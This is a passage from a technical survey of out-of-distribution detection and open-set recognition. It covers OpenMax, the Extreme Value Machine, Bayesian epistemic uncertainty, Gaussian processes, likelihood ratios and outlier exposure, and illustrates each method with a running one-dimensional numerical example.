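Volume, like density, depends on the coordinates. If we replace x with u = F(x), the share of training inputs at or below x, the region assigned to B becomes the interval from 0.5 to 1. The part beyond x = 5 then takes up only 0.1% of that interval, so the same linear rule has almost no open space risk.

Chow's reject option does not reduce open space risk, because it rejects inputs between the classes but still labels everything beyond them. With t = 0.2 and L = 20, the region labelled B shrinks from (0, 20] to about (0.35, 20], and the share of it that is open space rises slightly, from 0.750 to 0.763. Mahdavi and Carvalho accordingly say that such classifiers have infinite open space risk. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) makes the same distinction with the phrase "uncertain is not unknown".

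### A first classifier with limited territory

Scheirer and colleagues built their first method on the linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between two classes with the widest possible gap. It assigns every point on one side to the class, however far the point is from the boundary. Their "1-vs-set machine" adds a second, parallel boundary behind the class and accepts only points in the slab between the two. An optimiser then moves both boundaries to balance training errors against the width of the slab.

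In one dimension the slab is an interval, such as (0, 5], and the method rejects x = 10. In two or more dimensions the slab still extends without limit parallel to its boundaries. Scheirer and colleagues state that its open space risk is zero when the outer ball is very large, but they compare the slab with the whole ball. Their own formula divides by the volume of the accepted region, so the slab's risk tends to 1, because almost all of the slab lies far from the data.

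The slab nevertheless gave significantly higher F-measures (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than the corresponding linear machine in all but one comparison. Scheirer and colleagues trained on the image collection Caltech 256 and took the unfamiliar classes from ImageNet. They used the F-measure because accuracy is misleading when foreign inputs are common. A classifier that finds one of 100 genuine examples and correctly rejects 100,000 foreign ones is 99.9% accurate but practically useless.

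### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also wanted to measure how incomplete a list of classes is. They defined

openness = 1 − √[2 · |training classes| / (|testing classes| + |target classes|)]

where the vertical bars denote the number of classes and the target classes are those the system should recognise. If training and testing use the same classes and the system should recognise all of them, openness is 0. Adding class C to the numerical example gives two training classes, two target classes and three testing classes, so openness is 1 − √(4/5), or 11%.

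Geng and colleagues found that the openness formula can give a negative result. With three target classes, ten training classes and fifteen testing classes, openness is −5%. They replaced the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which gives 11% in this case.

Neither version measures how difficult the unknown classes are to detect. Class C adds 11% whether its members appear at x = 10, where many methods reject them, or at x = 2, where none can. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested this on networks trained with the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. When they increased the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 18% to 59% by the formula, but the AUROC fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. They also compared two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, which have the same openness. The AUROC was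 5 to 6 points lower for the set closer in meaning to the known classes.

### Probabilities that fall with distance

Later methods limit the region assigned to a class in every direction. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced the compact abating probability, a probability of class membership that decreases as a point moves from the known data towards open space. Applying a threshold to such a probability bounds the region.

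For class B in the numerical example, one such probability is exp[−(|x − 2|/2)²]. It is 1 at the mean of B, 0.37 at x = 0 and 10⁻⁷ at x = 10. With a threshold of 0.1, the class includes only the interval from −1.03 to 5.03, whatever the value of L. But the ordinary class probability p(B|x) keeps rising with x.

The designer still has to choose how quickly the probability falls. Several methods take the rate from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers and engineers use to estimate how often rare events occur. Its central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the distribution of this largest value approaches a limit as n grows. If the limit is not concentrated on a single value, it belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. The designer can therefore model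 the edge of a class without modeling its interior.

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, apply it in four steps:

1. For a training example x_i, find the nearest examples of other classes and halve their distances. Each half-distance is an estimate of how far the territory of x_i could extend.
2. Since distances can't be negative, the smallest ones have a lower limit. The theorem then gives a Weibull distribution.
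3. Fit that distribution to the half-distances, which gives a scale λ_i and a shape κ_i. The probability that a new input x falls within the territory of x_i is exp[−(‖x − x_i‖/λ_i)^κ_i].
4. Assign x to the class of the example with the highest probability, or answer "unknown" if even this probability is below a threshold.

To set the threshold, Rudd and colleagues leave some known classes out of training and treat them as unknown.

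The theorem describes the half-distances but not where unknown classes lie. In the numerical example, the territory of a training example near x = 5 extends roughly 2 units, so the method rejects x = 10. If class A had its mean at −100 instead of −2, the half-distances for members of B would be about 50, and the method would accept x = 10 as B. Moving A away enlarges the territory of B, even though the examples of B are unchanged and none has been observed near x = 10.

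### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) applied these ideas to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax layer and measures distance between vectors of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for instance, usually produces high logits for other sharks and for whales. A "fooling" image, constructed to make the network confident although people see no object in it, may have a high hammerhead logit without high logits for those other animals.

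Preparation takes two steps for each known class:

1. Average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Calculate the distance of each of those examples from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

OpenMax then processes a new input x as follows:

3. Rank the classes by their logits and take the top α. Bendale and Boult used α = 10.
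4. For the class at rank i, calculate W_i, the fitted probability that a distance would be smaller than that of x. A value near 1 means that x lies beyond practically all the training examples of that class.
5. Multiply the logit v_i by the weight ω_i = 1 − W_i(α − i)/α.
6. Give the unknown class the total amount removed, Σ v_i(1 − ω_i), as its logit.
7. Apply softmax to the revised logits, including the new one. Reject x if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

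The formula printed in the paper has 1 − W_i where the accompanying explanation requires W_i. As printed, the formula would penalise inputs close to the class average.

For the numerical example, take logits of −2x for A and 2x for B, with α = 2.

| Input | W for class B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | About 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0.03% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
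| x = 10 | About 1 | About 0% | 50% | 50% |

With ε = 0.8, OpenMax rejects x = 0 and x = 10 and accepts x = 2. The tie at x = 10 occurs because the top class can lose at most half its logit when α is 2. With α = 10 it can lose up to 90%, so if one of ten classes had a logit of 10 and the others 0, a W near 1 would give the unknown class a probability of 99.9%.

Like the energy score, OpenMax depends on the overall level of the logits, which training does not determine. If both logits were 50 lower, the revised logits at x = 2 would be −54 for A, −46 for B and 0 for the unknown class, so OpenMax would reject the most typical member of B with near certainty.

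The choice of a Weibull distribution is less well justified here than in the Extreme Value Machine. Small distances cannot fall below zero, but large ones may have no upper limit. For normally distributed classes like A and B, the theorem gives a Gumbel distribution for the largest distances. Bendale and Boult rely instead on earlier work that found Weibull distributions in the final scores of recognition systems.

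Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, with 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 unfamiliar categories and 15,000 artificial fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Its gain over the network without any rejection was 12.3 points. Part of the advantage came from the fooling images. Bendale and Boult also recommend tuning the settings with a sample of unfamiliar images, so the method isn't entirely independent of outside examples.

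### New classes and variants of known ones

Bendale and Boult observe that the 2013 definition doesn't specify how to measure distance or in which space. They chose the space of logits and proved that OpenMax limits open space risk there. Feature collapse weakens this guarantee, because a limited region of logits can correspond to an unlimited region of inputs. For example, the proof still holds for a network that ignores the second coordinate, but OpenMax accepts the input (2, 50).

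Whether an input belongs to an unknown class depends on how the classes are defined. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed belongs to a new class if the labels are breeds, but to a known class if the labels are "dog" and "cat". The photograph is the same in both cases, so its position relative to other photographs can't determine whether its class is new. Similarly, OpenMax moves the same amount of evidence to "unknown" at x = 10 whether the input is a changed B or something new, and "unknown" is the wrong answer for a changed B.

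Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax is unlikely to reject a new class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark, and that it often rejects ordinary ImageNet photographs containing several objects. For example, it rejected a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with a jeep, although both are known classes and it recognised each once the picture was cropped. Zhang and colleagues place outliers and deliberately altered inputs in open space alongside new classes, so being far from the data is different from belonging to a new class, even when a method gives both the same label.

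Vaze and colleagues found that common tests also fail to separate the two. In one, a network learns four kinds of vehicle and then has to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It could succeed by recognising new kinds of object or merely by detecting differences in colour and texture. The researchers proposed tests in which all the classes differ in one defined respect, such as bird species, and graded the unknown species by how many labelled attributes they share with known ones. "New class" then has a clear meaning within the test, but only because experts had already divided birds into species.

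The account fails completely for the new class C at x = 2. Its members lie in the middle of the training data, where labelling them B adds nothing to the open space risk.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether special methods for unknown classes are necessary. They found that classifiers that were better at separating their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones, even though they might have specialised too much to notice them. Across three methods on the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95.

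The ImageNet comparison covered networks of several designs and used MSP or related scores from existing classifiers. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They then improved a simple classifier to test whether it would also become better at detecting unknown classes. On TinyImageNet, the network learned 20 classes and had to detect 180 others. The published AUROC for MSP was 0.577, but that network had been trained for only 30 passes through the data. With 100 passes, the AUROC was 0.689. Longer training, more varied images and the maximum logit as the score raised it to 0.830, while accuracy on the known classes reached 84.2%. Similar improvements raised the AUROC of a specialised method, ARPL + CS, from a published 0.782 to 0.825. Over six benchmarks,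 the average difference between the two improved methods was only 0.03 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence that earlier comparisons used a poorly trained baseline, but weaker evidence that accuracy itself causes better detection. In one step on TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues added label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain answers, and raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points and AUROC by 4.8. Label smoothing acts directly on the logits, so it may have improved detection independently of accuracy.

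Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations for the correlation. The first is calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. They expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, and therefore less confident about unfamiliar inputs. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. The classifier in the numerical example is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet it assigns a probability close to 1 to x = 10 being a B.

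The second explanation has direct experimental support. As Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown ones. Difficult images stayed closer to the origin, where all the logits are small. An unfamiliar image that activates few learned features therefore has a low maximum logit. But this depends on how the network represents the image, so a low maximum logit can't be relied on to identify an unfamiliar object that strongly activates the features of a known class.

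Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may also weaken at high accuracy. One vision transformer detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, but it had seen some of those classes in earlier training. The later tests by Li and colleagues fit the trend only in part. Stronger classifiers accepted fewer ImageNet-OOD images, but even a very large one accepted more than half.

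## Ignorance of which model is right

All the scores described so far come from a single trained classifier. But a finite training set fits many classifiers about equally well, and their predictions may differ where examples are scarce. The fifth account takes agreement among these classifiers as a sign that the data support the prediction, and disagreement as a sign that the data don't determine the answer and that the input may be unlike the training examples.

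Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, distinguish this ignorance from label uncertainty by comparing a coin toss with the meaning of a Swahili word. Someone may be equally unsure whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can resolve it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no available information can resolve it before the toss.

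### Two parts of the entropy

A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior distribution p(w) over the possible values of its parameters w. It then weights each value by how well it predicts the labels in the training data D, which gives the posterior distribution over models:

p(w|D) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁|x₁, w) · … · p(y_n|x_n, w)

For a new input x, the classifier averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by the posterior:

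p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

The entropy of this averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information between y and w

The average entropy measures how uncertain the individual models' predictions of the label are, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much learning the true label of x is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right, so it represents epistemic uncertainty.

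The table below applies the formula to pairs of equally plausible models. Entropies are in bits, so two equally likely classes give an entropy of 1.

| Probability of B in the two models | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both models predict 50%, the uncertainty is all about the label, and learning the label wouldn't favour either model. When they confidently predict opposite labels, the uncertainty is all epistemic, and one label would eliminate one of the models. The averaged prediction is 50% in every row, so softmax confidence doesn't distinguish the cases.

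This separation could correct a problem with the label-uncertainty scores, which flagged ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects. If every plausible model splits its probability between the same two labels in the same proportions, the mutual information is zero and the photograph is not flagged. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, therefore recommend measuring disagreement between models instead of total entropy.

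### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights. Researchers use several approximations:

- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights.
- A variational method gives each weight its own distribution, usually an independent normal one, and fits these distributions to the posterior. Sampling the weights then produces as many networks as the user wants.
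- A Laplace approximation trains one network and places a normal distribution around its weights. The curvature of the loss determines the spread. Many users apply it only to the last layer.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a path through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is usually more accurate than the others but very expensive.

An ensemble has no explicit posterior, but Li and colleagues consider it a prominent way of representing epistemic uncertainty. Its members can have weights from separate regions of good weights, whereas a single normal distribution covers only one such region.

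### Distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales added a third category in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018). They distinguish uncertainty about the parameters from "distributional uncertainty", which arises when the training and test distributions differ. To represent it, their network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the class probabilities.

With two classes, a Dirichlet distribution reduces to a Beta distribution over the probability of class B. A network output of Beta(50, 50) is concentrated around 50%, which represents high confidence that the classes are about equally likely. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every probability is equally plausible. Both have an average of 50%, so both have a total entropy of 1 bit. But the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities is 0.007 bits for Beta(50, 50) and 0.28 bits for Beta(1,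 1), so it distinguishes a known 50% chance from an unknown one.

The network has to learn when to give a flat output, so Malinin and Gales train it to give concentrated distributions for ID inputs and flat ones for a chosen set of outside inputs. In the numerical example, it would learn to give a flat distribution at x = 10 if the outside set contained similar values. If not, its output there would depend on how it generalised from the outside inputs it did receive.

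### A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel

The strongest case for the Bayesian account needs no outside examples. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = exp[−(x − x′)²/(2l²)]

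The length scale l controls how quickly the relation fades. Before any training, the variance is 1 everywhere. After training on the inputs X, with noise of variance s² in the labels, it becomes

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)[k(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹k(X, x)

where I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is large near training inputs and close to 0 far from them, so the variance returns to its prior value.

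Suppose we train the process on 10,000 inputs from the numerical example, with classes A and B coded as −1 and 1, l = 1 and s² = 0.1. The variance is then below 0.001 at x = 0 and x = 2 but above 0.999 at x = 10. The process therefore accepts the ambiguous input at 0, which Chow's rule rejects, and flags the input at 10, which Chow's rule accepts.

The labels don't appear in the formula for the variance. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the subtracted term resembles a kernel density estimate, so the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus p(x). The best Bayesian detector therefore resembles a density threshold, and it also misses class C at x = 2. They also expect the estimate of p(x) to get much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

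### Models that agree outside the data

The account assumes that plausible models agree where there are data and disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning show with a thought experiment that Bayesian inference alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the only two hypotheses, g and h, give different answers for every input, and g generates the data within a limited region. The observations soon identify g, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including where there are no data.

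For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with normal noise of variance 1 and equal prior probabilities. After 40 observations from g, the odds in favour of g are typically around half a billion to one. Even if all 40 inputs lie between 0 and 1, the posterior uncertainty about the prediction is no greater at x = 1,000 than it is in that range.

A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but its plausible versions may still agree far from the data. Consider a logistic model of the numerical example with no intercept:

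p(B|x, w) = 1/[1 + exp(−wx)]

The correct slope w is 4. Suppose the posterior for the slope is normal with mean 4 and variance 1.

| Input | Averaged probability of B | Mutual information | Standard deviation of the logit wx |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| x = 2 | 99.8% | 0.006 bits | 2 |
| x = 10 | 99.996% | 0.0006 bits | 10 |

As x grows, the probability of B tends to 1 under every model with a positive slope and to 0 under every model with a negative slope. The averaged probability of B therefore tends to the posterior probability of a positive slope, which is 0.99997. The slope varies across models, but almost all of them predict B when x is large. Mutual information is therefore lower at x = 10 than at x = 2, the mean of B, so it makes x = 10 look less suspicious.

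The standard deviation of the logit ranks these inputs differently. It equals |x|, so the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 3.64, which flags x = 10. D'Angelo and Henning use this kind of measure, the spread of the function's values before softmax. Manchingal (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that researchers typically report mutual information for Bayesian models and variance for ensembles, which makes the methods hard to compare. In this example, the choice of measure determines whether x = 10 is flagged, even though the posterior is the same.

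### Priors implied by common architectures

A prior over a neural network's weights implies a prior over functions, which determines how the uncertainty behaves away from the data. The prior over functions is hard to study directly in an ordinary network. But a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process if its hidden layers are infinitely wide and its weight variances are scaled suitably. The activation function, the operation that each hidden unit applies, then determines the kernel. Inference is also exact, so a poor result cannot be due to a bad approximation of the posterior.

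D'Angelo and Henning used this correspondence to compare architectures on two-dimensional data from a mixture of two normal distributions. The RBF process's uncertainty followed the data closely, but a ReLU network's did so much less well. They attribute this to the ReLU network's prior variance, which isn't constant, and its kernel, which doesn't behave like a measure of distance.

A network with one hidden layer and one input illustrates both. With a weight variance of 2 and a bias variance of 1, the ReLU kernel gives a prior variance of 2 + 2x², which is 2 at x = 0 and 202 at x = 10. The correlation between the function's values is 0.76 for inputs 0 and 1, and 0.995 for inputs 5 and 10, even though the second pair is five times farther apart. Learning the exact value at 5 would therefore reduce the variance at 10 from 202 to 1.9. With an RBF kernel and l = 1, it would leave the variance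 at 10 practically unchanged.

The same mismatch appears with images. D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 examples for each task. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image from another dataset. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not by how much. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled the posteriors of small finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found similar patterns on the two-dimensional data.

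One reply is that designers can choose a prior suited to OOD detection. D'Angelo and Henning agree that this works in low-dimensional problems. Networks with a cosine activation have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty rises similarly with distance from the data. The Gaussian-process layer in SNGP, the distance-preserving method described earlier, uses a similar strategy with learned features.

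But such a prior has to cover the places where foreign inputs may appear. For instance, the prior variance of an RBF network shrinks far from where the designer expects the centres of its bumps to be. With a bump width of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for the centres, the variance at x = 10, excluding the bias's constant contribution, is only 0.5% of its value at 0. Raising the standard deviation to 30 increases this to 95%. With the smaller standard deviation, the network could be less uncertain at 10 than near the origin, even before training.

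Other methods adjust the prior over weights so that it implies a chosen prior over functions. According to D'Angelo and Henning, the methods they reviewed do this only within a region specified in advance. They compare this requirement to training on OOD examples, because the designer must decide where the network should be uncertain.

### A conflict with generalisation

A prior that makes a model uncertain outside its data may also make it less accurate. D'Angelo and Henning showed this on data from a periodic function by comparing an RBF prior, which allows many smooth functions, with a prior that favours periodic ones. The average squared error on new data was 0.014 with the periodic prior and 0.029 with the RBF prior. These errors varied a lot between runs, but the periodic prior also gave the training data a clearly higher probability.

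The periodic model remained confident beyond the range of the training inputs, so its uncertainty no longer showed where the data lay. D'Angelo and Henning use PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on a model's expected error on new data, to explain the conflict. This limit is lower when the posterior fits the data well and stays close to the prior. A prior restricted to suitable functions helps with this, but high uncertainty outside the data requires a prior that allows functions to continue in many different ways.

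As with the SNLI sentence pairs, whether this is a failure depends on whether the user wants to detect a change of source or to avoid wrong predictions. A model of tides trained on January's measurements can predict June's heights if the tides keep the same rhythm, so its confidence may be justified even though none of its training data came from June.

### More training data

Epistemic uncertainty is by definition the part that more data can reduce. Li and colleagues regard this as a fundamental objection to using it to detect OOD inputs. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would collapse onto one set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, but OOD inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

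They illustrated the effect with a linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, trained on features from a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet-1K. They used a Laplace approximation for the posterior over the classifier's parameters. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a classifier with a single best-fitting set of parameters. The OOD score was the largest softmax probability of the averaged prediction. This score also includes label uncertainty, so the experiment didn't test mutual information separately.

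A smaller signal can rank inputs just as well. If a hundred times more data reduce the variance of the slope in the logistic example from 1 to 0.01, the standard deviation of the logit falls from 10 to 1 at x = 10 and from 2 to 0.2 at x = 2. The order of the inputs stays the same, so the AUROC of this score does too. A fixed threshold would miss x = 10, but the user could lower it using ID inputs.

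The argument from unlimited data also depends on the model. Suppose all the training inputs lie between −5 and 5, and there are enough of them to determine the function exactly in that interval. The variance at x = 10 would then be 0 under the RBF kernel, because functions from this process are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Under the rougher kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the variance would be 1 − exp(−10), or about 0.99995, because it depends on the distance to the nearest known value. The argument therefore holds for the RBF kernel and for models with a fixed number of parameters that the data can identify, but not for every Bayesian model.

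If the right model lies outside the family under consideration, more data may not help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this mismatch as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty. In the numerical example, every two-class model excludes class C. If they all agree on "B" at x = 2, their agreement gives no evidence about whether the list of classes is complete.

In practice, training sets are sometimes very small. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained variational Bayesian networks on a few thousand images or fewer and sampled 500 networks from each posterior. For handwritten digits, they used four OOD sources, covering clothing, other writing systems and letters in unusual fonts. The table gives the average AUROC over these sources.

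| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian network, total entropy | Bayesian network, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian networks had a large advantage, particularly with 500 training images, where the ordinary network did worse than chance. Their mutual information also became a better signal as the training set grew, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because the digit networks also had to learn their features, and 5,000 images may be too few for contraction to outweigh the benefit of better features.

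Averaging over models seems to matter more here than isolating the epistemic part of the uncertainty, since total entropy did about as well as mutual information. Some of the Bayesian network's advantage may also come from better classification, since with 500 images it labelled 92.6% of ordinary digits correctly, against 84.2% for the ordinary network.

The result didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where Raina and Schmah used 5,000 training images and a prior based on weights pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Mutual information had an average AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.91 for total entropy and 0.90 for the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned network. Raina and Schmah attribute the weakness to the simple normal prior, since the digit networks had a more flexible one. That is plausible, but the dataset and architecture also changed. The maximum logit, taken after averaging the logits over the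 sampled networks, scored best at 0.93, but it doesn't measure disagreement between those networks.

### Disputes about the split

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the designer's choices. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can move uncertainty from one category to the other. If a second feature separates classes A and B, for example, the uncertainty at x = 0 becomes reducible, but the classifier needs more data to learn the boundary in two dimensions. They conclude that the distinction makes sense only relative to a fixed set of features, classes and candidate models.

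The entropy formula can also classify ignorance as randomness. Under the flat Beta distribution, where every probability of B is equally plausible, the average entropy is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Nearly three quarters of the uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric, although nobody has established that the outcome is random. The formula would divide the uncertainty about a coin of completely unknown bias in the same way.

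Manchingal's alternative is a network that can assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among the members. If it assigns all its belief to "A or B", the probability of B may be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the width of this range measures the ignorance. For a coin known to be fair, the network would assign half its belief to each outcome, so the range would have zero width.

In *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, Wang and Aitchison (2021) reject the assumption that OOD uncertainty must be epistemic. Someone who has to label a picture of a radio as either a cat or a dog can only reasonably choose at random. They consider that randomness aleatoric because no further study of cats and dogs would make either label correct.

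They turn this idea into a likelihood by imagining S annotators who label each image independently. An image enters the training set only if they all agree, so the probability that it has no well-defined label is

P(undefined|x) = 1 − [p(1|x)^S + … + p(K|x)^S]

With ten annotators and two classes, the probability that the annotators don't all agree is 99.8% when the classes are equally likely and 9.6% when one class has a probability of 99%. The formula for this probability lets a Bayesian network train on out-of-distribution images by treating them as cases where the annotators disagreed.

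Wang and Aitchison tested this method with CIFAR-10 as the ID source, small ImageNet pictures as the outside training images and SVHN house numbers as the OOD source. The AUROC was 0.904 for an ordinary Bayesian network, 0.933 for non-Bayesian outlier exposure and 0.973 for their method. Their method differs from non-Bayesian outlier exposure in both its likelihood and its use of Bayesian inference, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

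## Odds against a stated alternative source

Wang and Aitchison chose the outside pictures from which their network learned where to be uncertain. On the sixth account, such a choice is part of the question, because nobody can tell whether an input comes from elsewhere until someone states what inputs from elsewhere are like. An input is then OOD if it is sufficiently more probable under the stated source than under the training source. Li and colleagues end their criticism of existing methods by similarly recommending that researchers at least aim to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

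### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a share π of new inputs, the base rate, comes from a foreign source with density p_OOD(x). The rest come from the training source, with density p_ID(x). Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD|x) = π·p_OOD(x) / [π·p_OOD(x) + (1 − π)·p_ID(x)]

Dividing this by P(ID|x) gives the odds:

P(OOD|x) / P(ID|x) = [π/(1 − π)] · g(x), where g(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x)

The likelihood ratio g(x) is the only part of the odds that depends on the input, so changing the base rate alters the probabilities but not the ranking of the inputs.

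The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, states that among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one that flags the inputs with the highest g catches the most OOD inputs. To see why, suppose a rule flags a group of inputs with g = 2 but accepts a group with g = 5, and each group contains 1% of ID inputs. The groups then contain 2% and 5% of OOD inputs, so flagging the second group instead of the first catches another 3% of OOD inputs without adding false alarms.

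The numerical example gives very different results for two possible sources. The first is uniform from −20 to 20, which could model a sensor that can fail in any way. The second is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, which could model counterfeit coins that vary less in weight than genuine ones.

| Input | g, uniform source | g, narrow source |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.46 | 0.005 |
| x = 2 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
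| x = 10 | 10¹³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴² |

The order of x = 2 and x = 10 reverses between the two alternatives, although the training distribution and the inputs are the same. With a base rate of 1%, x = 2 has a 0.1% probability of being OOD under the first alternative and 3.9% under the second. At this base rate, no input is more likely to be OOD than ID under the second alternative, because g would have to exceed 99 and its maximum is 4.

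The ratio is also meaningful for class C, which has the same distribution as B. If C is the stated source, g is about 2 for every input that looks like a B. If C has a base rate of 20%, each of these inputs has a one in three chance of being a C, so the user knows how far to trust the label "B".

Under the narrow source, x = 10 is almost certainly ID by Bayes' rule, yet neither source would realistically produce it. The ratio only compares the two sources, so it can't be used to detect when both are wrong. Using it requires the same closed-world assumption as before, with two sources instead of a fixed list of classes.

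### Choosing the wrong alternative

Choosing the wrong alternative source can make a detector much worse. The table below compares three detectors, each with a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs. The third is designed for an equal mix of OOD inputs from the two sources.

| Assumed source | Inputs flagged | Uniform OOD inputs caught | Narrow OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beyond ±3.64 | 82% | 0.05% |
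| Narrow | 1.87 to 2.13 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Half of each | Beyond ±4.64, and 1.89 to 2.11 | 77% | 18% |

The first detector makes the same decisions as the density threshold, so it misses almost every narrow OOD input. The second catches only 20% of these inputs even though it uses the correct density, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other rule with the same false-alarm rate can catch more.

The third detector does almost as well as the better specialist against each source. Someone who is unsure about the alternative can therefore include several possibilities with little loss of performance in this example. But the mixture does not help against a source it leaves out. For example, if the OOD inputs were narrowly distributed around −2, all three detectors would miss almost all of them.

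### Learning the ratio from examples

A designer can collect examples of foreign photographs, even though nobody can write down the density of all of them. One could fit a density model to each source and divide one density by the other, as in the background-model correction for generative models. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ordinary binary classifier can learn the same ranking directly.

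Suppose the classifier assigns probability q to "ID" at some input x. Its expected cross-entropy loss there is proportional to

−(1 − π)·p_ID(x)·log q − π·p_OOD(x)·log(1 − q)

The value of q that minimises this expression is P(ID|x). If the training set contains equal numbers of ID and outside examples, the ratio is g = (1 − q)/q, and the user can insert the real base rate afterwards. For example, an output of 20% for "ID" means g = 4. If 1% of inputs are OOD, this input has a 3.9% probability of being OOD.

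Bitterwolf and colleagues use this result to explain why density models perform poorly on photographs. Using a density threshold amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are evenly spread, so it ranks images exactly as an ideal classifier trained to separate the training images from uniform noise would. They argue that learning to distinguish photographs of animals from noise provides little useful information about photographs of other things. Images of natural objects would be a more relevant comparison.

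### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used outside examples without training a separate detector. Outlier exposure teaches the classifier itself to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an outside example. The loss is

average over ID examples of −log p(y|x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x)

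where K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second part. For an outlier in a two-class problem, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a second term of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31. The usual MSP score can then detect inputs that resemble the outliers, because their largest softmax probability is low.

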